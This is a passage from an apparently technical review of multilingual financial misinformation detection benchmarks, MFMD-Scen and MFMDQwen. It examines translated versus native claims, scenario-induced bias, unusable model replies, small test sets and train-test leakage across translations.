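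Local evidence matters only if the test involves evidence. The MFMD-Scen prompt contains none in any language, so the Greek and English versions don't differ in this respect. For a system that searches the web, local evidence could matter a lot, because the answer to every translated claim is on Snopes in English, while a native claim may depend on a local document. One claim in CHEF is that 120,800 students took Chengdu's high school entrance exam in 2019 but there were only 43,000 places. Both numbers are real, but the first covers the whole city and the second only its central districts. A checker has to find a Chinese document that explains this. Financial claims can mislead in the same way, for instance by comparing a whole group's debts with the profits of one subsidiary.

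The critic is therefore right that a high score on the Greek claims would not show that a model can detect Greek financial misinformation. But Liu and colleagues translated the claims to make a fairer comparison across languages. If a model does worse on native Chinese claims than on native English ones, the Chinese claims may simply be harder. Testing the same claims in different languages removes this explanation.

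Let A(x, y) be a model's accuracy on claims that originated in language y and that it reads in language x. The gap between two native test sets then has two parts:

A(Chinese, Chinese) − A(English, English) = [A(Chinese, English) − A(English, English)] + [A(Chinese, Chinese) − A(Chinese, English)]

The first bracket is the effect of changing the language, and the second is the effect of changing the claims. Suppose a model gets 85% of the English claims right, 82% of their Chinese translations and 70% of native Chinese claims. Changing the language lowers accuracy by 3 percentage points, and changing the claims lowers it by another 12. A translated test set measures only the first drop, so it would make this model look much better at detecting Chinese misinformation than it is.

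Even the first bracket can include more than the effect of language. A model may have read the English fact-check during training, which would help it with the English version in particular. Translation quality can also differ between languages. *XFEVER* (Chang, Kruengkrai and Yamagishi, 2023) provides a way to check this, because it translates FEVER, an English collection of claims and evidence, into six languages and includes both professional and machine translations in its test set. If a model does worse on the machine translations of the same claims, the difference is due to translation quality rather than language.

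A better design would also translate in the other direction, turning native Chinese financial claims into English and testing a model on both versions. If the model did better in English on American claims but in Chinese on Chinese ones, familiarity with the subject would probably matter more than general skill in either language.

### What finance could borrow from general fact-checking data

X-FACT divides its test claims into three sets: one with the same languages and fact-checking sites as the training data, one with the same languages but new sites, and one with new languages. Scoring the sets separately helps distinguish failure on new sites from failure on new languages. The best macro-F1 among the 2021 models fell from about 0.42 on the first set to less than 0.17 on each of the other two. Financial datasets need a test with new sites just as much, because a model trained on Weibo21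 or Fin-Fact can learn patterns specific to one source.

Gupta and Srikumar also worked with Factly, an Indian fact-checking organisation, to define seven common labels, and matched each site's ratings to them by hand. For example, "exaggerated" became "partly true". Their examples show the original label beside the new one, so readers can question the choice. Fin-Fact would be easier to interpret if its creators had explained their conversion similarly.

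One experiment with X-FACT gives a reason not to rely on English training data. When Gupta and Srikumar added English claims from PolitiFact, average scores fell slightly on all three test sets. Some of the drops were within the variation between runs. But for a model that used the claim and details such as its source and date, macro-F1 on new languages fell from 0.167 to 0.144. They suggest that the added claims were too political. The model was small by current standards, so a modern one might not have this problem. Researchers still use X-FACT. For example, *SEEK* (2026) uses it to test multilingual fact-checking.

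The numerical task at CheckThat! 2025 is closer to finance, since it covers claims that depend on quantities or dates. The English part builds on *QuanTemp* (2024), a collection of real claims with evidence from the web. According to *ClaimIQ at CheckThat! 2025* (2025), every team received 100 passages per claim, ranked by the word-matching method BM25, and had to label the claim "true", "false" or "conflicting". Giving every team the same passages makes it easier to compare how well their systems judge evidence. The "conflicting" label also covers claims that the evidence only partly supports, so it suits financial statements that are accurate but misleading.

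The 2026 edition keeps the claims but adds new test sets to avoid leakage. It also supplies 20 lines of reasoning written by GPT-4o-mini for each training claim, and scores systems on how highly they rank the reasoning that leads to the correct verdict. Ranking would be a more informative way to score financial explanations than counting the words they share with a fact-check.

The task is a limited substitute for financial data because many of its numerical claims have nothing to do with finance, such as the one about school places in Chengdu. English also attracted the most teams in 2025, with 10 of the 13 working on the English claims, compared with four on Spanish and Arabic (V, Setty and colleagues, 2025).

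The easiest way to get native financial claims may be to pick them out of existing datasets such as X-FACT. It has about 1,250 claims per language, and reading those for one language would take less work than screening the 1,788 claims for MFMD-Scen did. If 5% were financial, this would yield about 60 claims per language, or 1,560 in all. Sixty claims are too few to train a model in any one language, but enough for a first native test in Arabic, Bengali, Hindi or Spanish. Chinese, Greek, Japanese and Korean would need another source, because X-FACT doesn't cover them.

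## What the multilingual tests have found

Most of the evidence on languages other than English comes from two projects by Liu and colleagues. MFMD-Scen tests existing models on the same 144 claims in English, Chinese, Greek and Bengali, and MFMDQwen is a model fine-tuned on data in those four languages. The best models from 2025 judged the translated claims about as well as the English originals, but many models failed to identify most of the true claims. MFMDQwen has a much higher average score than the models it was compared with, but some of the test sets are too small to show whether tuning helped in a particular language.

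### Accuracy on mostly false claims

For MFMD-Scen, Liu and colleagues gave 22 models one claim at a time, without evidence, and asked them to answer "True" or "False". The newest, such as GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025. The table gives averages over all 22 models.

| | English | Chinese | Greek | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82.1% | 80.0% | 80.5% | 76.2% |
| F1, label "false" | 0.897 | 0.882 | 0.886 | 0.855 |
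| F1, label "true" | 0.489 | 0.463 | 0.462 | 0.412 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Models above 84.0% accuracy | 11 | 8 | 9 | 9 |

The last row uses 84.0% because a program that labels every claim false is right on 84.0% of these claims. That program's macro-F1 is only 0.46, but its F1 for false claims is 0.913, which is above the models' average in every language.

Accuracy hides large differences between models. GPT-4.1 was right on 89.6% of the English claims and Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning mode off, on 82.6%. Judging by their scores for each label, GPT-4.1 recognised 16 of the 23 true claims and Qwen3-8B only three.

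The F1 scores exaggerate the difference in the other direction. A detector that is right on 90% of the false claims and 90% of the true ones would mislabel about 12 false claims as true and correctly identify 21 true ones, so its F1 would be 0.94 for false claims but only 0.74 for true ones. Part of the gap between 0.897 and 0.489 in the table therefore comes from the test having far more false claims than true ones. The rest reflects lower accuracy on true claims, at least for GPT-4.1, which was right on 93% of the false claims and 70% of the true ones, and Qwen3-8B, which was right on 96% and 13%.

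GPT-4.1 wrongly flagged seven of the 23 true claims, a false-alarm rate of 30%. These errors would matter more in daily use than in this test. If 1 in 100 posts were false, only about 3% of the detector's alarms would be correct. That share could be much higher, because Snopes picks true claims that sound doubtful, and most true posts don't. The false-alarm rate is also uncertain, since with so few claims its 95% interval runs from about 16% to 51%.

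### The gap between languages

The averages suggest that models are worse in Bengali, but this is not true of the best ones.

| Model | English | Chinese | Greek | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 89.6% | 84.7% | 89.0% | 88.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 86.8% | 85.4% | 89.6% | 88.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning on | 86.1% | 90.3% | 88.9% | 90.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.7% | 88.2% | 88.2% | 86.1% |
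| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.8% | 84.0% | 87.5% | 85.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 87.5% | 84.0% | 79.2% | 72.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | 83.3% | 81.9% | 83.3% | 77.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 88.2% | 72.9% | 81.3% | 30.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 66.7% | 48.6% | 41.0% | 47.9% |

The first five models average 86.8% in English and 87.8% in Bengali. The drop in Bengali comes from older, smaller or less multilingual models, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mixtral 8x7B.

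Llama's 30.6% in Bengali has a different cause. Its scores for the two labels are only possible if it gave a usable verdict on 52 of the 144 claims and got 44 of those right. It may have refused the others, or answered in a form the scoring program could not read. Either way, the model would be useless for checking Bengali posts with this prompt, but the score is a poor measure of how well it judges them. Without Llama, the gap between the English and Bengali averages shrinks from 5.9 to 3.5 percentage points.

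Unusable replies distort the published macro-F1 scores much more, because the scoring program seems to count them as a third label. The same may have happened with GPT-4o on FinGuard. DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning has a published macro-F1 of 0.498 in English and 0.836 in Bengali. The low English score appears to result from one unusable reply, and averaged over the two real labels it is 0.75. The macro-F1 row in the first table therefore uses only the scores for "false" and "true".

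The same problem affects a conclusion about long texts. Liu and colleagues also tested most of the models on FinDVer, CHEF and BanMANI, which supply evidence with each claim, and attributed the Mistral models' low scores to difficulty with complex documents. But Mistral 7B scored 5.9% on BanMANI, where the model chooses between "manipulated" and "not manipulated". Even a model that understood none of the documents would score around 50% if it answered in the right format, so most of Mistral 7B's replies must have been unusable.

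#### Native Chinese posts

GPT-4.1 was more accurate on native Chinese claims than on translated ones, although native claims might be expected to be harder because they concern local companies and institutions. It was right on 88.8% of 500 finance posts from Weibo21, half of them fake. On the translated Chinese claims, it was right on 87% of the false ones and 74% of the true ones, which would give about 80% on a balanced set.

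But the two sets contain different claims. A Weibo post is often longer than a Snopes claim and keeps the wording of the rumour. Weibo21's fake and real posts also come from separate sources, which may reveal the label even to an untuned model. The posts have been public since 2021, so discussions of them could have been in the training data of all these models. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that translated claims always make a model look better than it is.

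### What happens when the model plays an investor

MFMD-Scen's main purpose is to test whether a model changes its verdict when the prompt gives it a role, such as a retail investor (a private person who invests their own money). Whether a company made a donation doesn't depend on who is asking, so the verdict should stay the same. Let c be the claim and s the scenario. The model's verdicts without and with the scenario are

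l_base = the label l with the highest P(l | c)

l_scen = the label l with the highest P(l | s, c)

and the bias is the change in F1 against the gold labels:

Bias = | F1(l_scen, l_gold) − F1(l_base, l_gold) |

Liu and colleagues calculate this separately for false and true claims. They also report the sign, so a negative number means that the scenario lowered F1. For example, Qwen3-8B with reasoning had an F1 of 0.455 on true English claims. In one scenario about following friends into an investment, its F1 fell to 0, so the change was −0.455 and the bias was 0.455.

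The formula can miss changes that cancel out. If a scenario makes a model misjudge five true claims it had gotten right, and correctly judge five other true claims it had gotten wrong, F1 stays the same and the bias is zero even though ten verdicts changed. Counting changed verdicts would measure inconsistency more directly.

#### Retail investors and herd behaviour

The scenarios combine three roles (retail investor, professional investor and company owner) with five tendencies from behavioural finance: overconfidence, fear of losses, following the crowd, fixating on past prices, and looking for confirmation. Each combination has an explicit version, which usually names the tendency, and an implicit version, which describes a situation instead. The table shows the average change in F1 for true claims.

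| Scenario | English | Chinese | Greek | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail investor following the crowd, implicit | −0.184 | −0.216 | −0.209 | −0.211 |
| Retail investor following the crowd, explicit | −0.090 | −0.096 | −0.081 | −0.095 |
| Retail investor, all implicit | −0.081 | −0.115 | −0.125 | −0.118 |
| Professional, all implicit | −0.049 | −0.068 | −0.079 | −0.068 |
| Company owner, all implicit | −0.068 | −0.102 | −0.098 | −0.101 |
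| Retail investor, all explicit | −0.057 | −0.079 | −0.077 | −0.077 |
| Professional, all explicit | −0.045 | −0.059 | −0.057 | −0.058 |
| Company owner, all explicit | −0.067 | −0.091 | −0.088 | −0.080 |

The implicit crowd scenario for retail investors has the largest effect in every language, though some others come close. In English, it lowered the average F1 for true claims from 0.489 to 0.305, while the version for professional investors lowered F1 by 0.176. With the retail version, five of the 22 models no longer recognised any true English claims. The F1 for false claims rose slightly, from 0.897 to 0.917. The models had become more likely to label any claim false, which adds few errors when 84% of the claims are false.

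In that scenario, the user's friends, whose last tip made a profit, are investing in a new company, and online discussion of its shares is surging. Many share promotion schemes look like this to the investors drawn into them. A model that becomes suspicious is reacting sensibly to the story, but it then wrongly doubts an unrelated claim. The instruction to "take the scenario information into account" encourages this mistake.

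The effect of the retail role itself is much weaker. Retail investors have the largest drop in the implicit scenarios, but company owners have the largest drop in the explicit ones in all four languages. If playing a retail investor generally made models do worse, the order of the roles should not depend on how the scenario is written. The particular stories in the implicit scenarios are the more likely cause of the larger retail drop there.

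MFMD-Scen also lacks a neutral control. The basic prompt contains neither a scenario nor the instruction to consider one, and 26 of the 30 scenarios lowered the average F1 for true English claims. Perhaps any added story makes models answer "false" more often. Giving the model an irrelevant role, such as a gardener painting a fence, would show how much of the drop is related to investing.

#### Asian markets

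Liu and colleagues tested the effect of naming a market, but only in English. In scenarios with retail investors, the average F1 for true claims fell by 0.071 when the market was mainland China, 0.048 for the wider Asia-Pacific region, 0.054 for the United Arab Emirates and 0.027 for Europe. It rose by 0.035 for the United States.

Two models account for half of the drop for China. One of them, DeepSeek-V3.2 without reasoning, had the same scores in that scenario as a program that always answers "false". Among the best models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 0.139 and GPT-4.1 lost 0.116. These changes correspond to only a few verdicts, because recognising one more true claim would raise GPT-4.1's F1 by about 0.03. For professional investors in the Asia-Pacific region, the average change was just −0.004.

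The scenarios also differ in more than location. The American retail investor responds to "claims of guaranteed profits", while the Chinese one is influenced by policy changes and social media sentiment. Isolating the effect of the market would require keeping the description the same and changing only the country's name. The results show that a scenario can easily sway some models, but not that models in general distrust information because it comes from Asia.

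### Nineteen human judges

Liu and colleagues also asked 19 volunteers with investment experience to judge the 144 English claims from what they already knew. Eleven came from mainland China, and two each from Europe, the Asia-Pacific region, Australia and the United Arab Emirates.

| Judges | F1, label "false" | F1, label "true" |
|---|---|---|
| Mainland China (11) | 0.675 | 0.418 |
| Europe (2) | 0.793 | 0.525 |
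| Asia-Pacific (2) | 0.860 | 0.351 |
| Australia (2) | 0.843 | 0.479 |
| United Arab Emirates (2) | 0.763 | 0.377 |
| Average of 22 models, no scenario | 0.897 | 0.489 |

The 19 people averaged about 0.73 for false claims and 0.42 for true ones, so the typical model did better on both. Liu and colleagues call the behaviour of large models "superhuman". But the models may have been trained on the Snopes articles, while the volunteers had to rely on memory and most of them were probably reading a foreign language. The comparison shows that people often can't tell whether a viral claim is true without looking it up.

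The differences between regions mean very little because each region had only two volunteer judges, and one well-informed person can change a region's score substantially. Liu and colleagues name the model closest to the people of each region, but a different pair could easily have matched a different model.

### MFMDQwen

MFMDQwen extends FMDLlama's approach to four languages. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned one of Alibaba's open Qwen models on MFMD4Instruction, which has 4,837 training items written as instructions with answers. They tested it on the nine test sets of MFMDBench. One contains the original English claims, three contain their translations into the other languages, and the other five come from FinDVer, RFC-Bench, Weibo21, CHEF and BanMANI. MFMDQwen's average macro-F1 was 0.818, compared with 0.674 for the best of the other models.

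#### Twenty-nine claims per language

The four test sets of original or translated Snopes claims have 29 items each, so one claim changes accuracy by 3.4 percentage points. A score of 26 out of 29, or 90%, has a 95% confidence interval of about 74% to 96%. If the sets have the same label balance as the full 144 claims, only four or five of the 29 are true, and a program that always answers "false" would get 24 or 25 right. A model that scored 26 would get only one or two more claims right than that program.

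Macro-F1 is even less stable. Suppose a set has five true and 24 false claims. A model that correctly classifies three of the true claims and 23 of the false ones has a macro-F1 of 0.80, which rises to 0.88 if it classifies one more true claim correctly. The average over nine test sets gives the 29 Greek claims the same weight as the 1,652 paragraphs from RFC-Bench, so a few classifications on small sets can noticeably change the final score.

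#### Where the lead in the average comes from

For most of the models compared with MFMDQwen, the preprint's results table lists the same scores on Weibo21 as on RFC-Bench. These test sets differ in language, size and difficulty, so the matching scores are probably a copying error.

The error can't explain the whole lead. Each test set contributes a ninth of the average, so closing a gap of 0.144 through one column would require the correct scores to be 1.3 higher, and F1 can't exceed 1. The likely effect is about 0.03, a ninth of the difference between scores reported elsewhere for the two test sets. *All That Glisters Is Not Gold* found that untuned models score about 50% on single RFC-Bench paragraphs, while Qwen3-8B scored about 77% on Weibo21 in the MFMD-Scen tests. If the Weibo21 scores replaced the RFC-Bench ones, the competitors' averages are too high and MFMDQwen's real lead is larger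 than reported. If the RFC-Bench scores replaced the Weibo21 ones, the real lead is smaller.

RFC-Bench probably accounts for much of MFMDQwen's lead, since it supplies 1,805 of the 4,837 training items. On RFC-Bench data, fine-tuning raised the scores of the models in *Fact4ac at the Financial Misinformation Detection Challenge Task* from near 50% to about 96%, probably by training them to detect rewritten text. If MFMDQwen had the same advantage over an untuned competitor, RFC-Bench alone would add 0.05 to its lead.

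Unusable replies could account for another part of the gap to MFMDQwen. If the scoring program again counted them as a third label, a model with a macro-F1 of 0.75 would lose 0.25 on every two-label test set where it gave even one such reply. If this happened on four of the nine sets, the model's average would fall by 0.11, which is most of the gap. A tuned model has learned the required format, so it would rarely lose points this way. Consistent formatting is an advantage, but a developer can also get it by restricting the model's output to the permitted labels.

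FinDVer is a better test of whether the tuning improved the model's judgment, because each answer depends on a document. MFMDQwen reached 70% accuracy on it, lower than both its untuned base model and Qwen3-8B with reasoning.

#### Errors that may not be errors

MFMDQwen made some clear mistakes on the test sets. For example, it labelled as supported a FinDVer claim that the staffing company AMN Healthcare earned 54% of its revenue through one type of programme and about 27% from the hospital group Kaiser. The company's report gives 17% for Kaiser. The 54% figure is correct, which may be why the model accepted the whole claim.

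Another case is doubtful. The claim is that a company's working capital deficit (the excess of its short-term debts over its short-term assets) grew by "approximately 38.33%", from $84,255 to $116,603. The gold label is "refuted", and Liu and colleagues present the model's answer of "entailed" as a failure of arithmetic. The increase is $32,348, which is 38.39% of $84,255. The claim is off by 0.06 percentage points and includes the word "approximately", so most readers would accept it. A system that recalculates the figure would need a rule for how much rounding to allow, and FinDVer's label implies a very strict one.

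A Bengali example from BanMANI is also hard to call false. The post says that City Bank and American Express launched the first airport lounge, and the gold label is "manipulated" because the article is about their second international lounge. But the same article mentions that the company had already launched the country's first airport lounge. The post summarizes the article badly, but its claim may be true. It is also unclear how confusing the two lounges would lead a reader to make a costly decision.

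### Could the training data contain a translation of a test claim?

Each of the 144 claims exists in four languages. If the Greek version of a claim is in the training set and the Bengali version is in the test set, a model could learn the answer in Greek and reproduce it in Bengali. The paired paragraphs in RFC-Bench have the same problem, but it is worse here because a translation has the same label as the original, so the model only has to recognise the claim. In RFC-Bench, it would also have to detect what had changed.

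Suppose the researchers split each language separately at random, with 29 claims for testing and 115 for training. The chance that all three other versions of a test claim are also in test sets is

(29 / 144)³ ≈ 0.008

so over 99% of test claims would have at least one translation in the training data. A high score in Bengali would then show mainly that the model can match translations.

One of the published errors suggests that the test sets contain the same claims in every language. MFMDQwen wrongly labelled as false the claim that Amazon had asked the public for donations to pay sick leave to contractors and seasonal workers during the COVID-19 pandemic. Liu and colleagues report similar errors on the Chinese, Greek and Bengali versions, so this claim seems to be in all four test sets. If the 144 claims had been split at random separately for each language, the expected number of claims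 in all four test sets would be 144 × (29/144)⁴, or about 0.24, and the chance of at least one would be about 21%. If the researchers used the same 29 claims in every language, there is certain to be at least one.

The example therefore suggests a common split, though one claim can't prove it. The errors also suggest one, because a model that had seen the claim labelled "true" in another language would be less likely to get it wrong four times. A list of the claims in each test set would settle the question.

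Using the same split in every language prevents this leakage but leaves only 29 different test claims. The four test sets are not 116 independent tests, because a model that lacks information about the Amazon donations will probably get that claim wrong in every language. The average over the four languages is therefore not much more precise than the score in one.

### What the results say about transfer

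Transfer between languages can mean that a model uses knowledge learned in one language to judge a claim in another. The MFMD-Scen results are good evidence that the best models do this for well-known claims. A Snopes article about Amazon is in English and may have no Bengali equivalent, yet these models were about as accurate on the Bengali versions of claims as on the English ones. The evidence would be stronger if Liu and colleagues compared verdicts claim by claim, since a model can be equally accurate in two languages but get different claims wrong in each.

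Transfer can also mean that fine-tuning in one language improves detection in another. MFMDQwen's average doesn't test this, because its training data includes all four languages. A direct test would compare the untuned model with two fine-tuned models, one trained with Greek items and one without, on Greek claims that neither fine-tuned model had seen in any language. If the model trained without Greek items improved as much as the other, collecting Greek training data would be unnecessary for claims of this kind.

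Neither form of transfer would give a model information about what a Greek bank announced yesterday. There may be no English text to learn from when a claim is local. The drop in performance from English to Greek could be much larger for such claims, but neither project has native Greek claims to measure it with.

### What an adequate test would need

Liu and colleagues published both studies in July 2026, and there seem to be no published scores yet for newer models on the same claims. Testing newer models would be easy, but it would not fix the problems with the data. It could make one of them worse, because newer models are more likely to have been trained on the Snopes articles that the labels come from. The organisers of the Workshop on Multilingual and Multicultural Evaluation warn more generally that translating benchmarks "likely isn't enough".

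The claims should be native to the language, taken from posts that circulated in it and kept in their original wording. They should be newer than the training data of the models being tested. True and false claims should come from the same kinds of post, or a model can learn to recognise the source, as it could with Weibo21.

If a model is right 85% of the time, testing it on about 200 claims gives a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus five percentage points. To measure accuracy on true and false claims separately with that precision, a test needs about 200 of each per language. X-FACT might supply about 60 financial claims per language, which would give an interval of plus or minus nine points even with both labels combined.

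Comparing two models takes slightly more claims. If exactly one of the two models is right on 15% of the claims, a test needs about 460 claims to have an 80% chance of detecting a real five-point difference in accuracy. A test with 29 claims would usually miss a difference of that size.

True claims will be the hardest to find. Only 16% of the MFMD-Scen claims are true, and at that rate researchers would have to collect 1,250 financial fact-checks to get 200 true ones. They could instead take posts that no fact-checker has examined and check them by hand. This takes more work but produces the ordinary true statements that fact-checkers ignore.

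Multilingual tests should report separate scores for each label. A balanced test set doesn't have the same mix of true and false claims as a real stream of posts, but readers can combine recall and the false-alarm rate with any base rate to estimate what share of alarms would be correct. Unusable replies should count as errors and also have their own column, so that a formatting problem isn't mistaken for a language problem.

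All versions of a claim, including its translations, should be in either the training data or the test data, not both. The same applies to copies of one rumour that name different companies, such as fake coupon offers, unless the purpose is to test whether a model recognises a familiar scam.

Each claim should come with a saved collection of documents published before a stated date, in English and the language of the claim. Researchers could then test a model with no evidence, with only the English documents, and with all the documents. For Sun Zheyuan's earthquake articles, the correct verdict would change from "not enough information" to "false" once the collection included the company's Chinese-language reply to investors.
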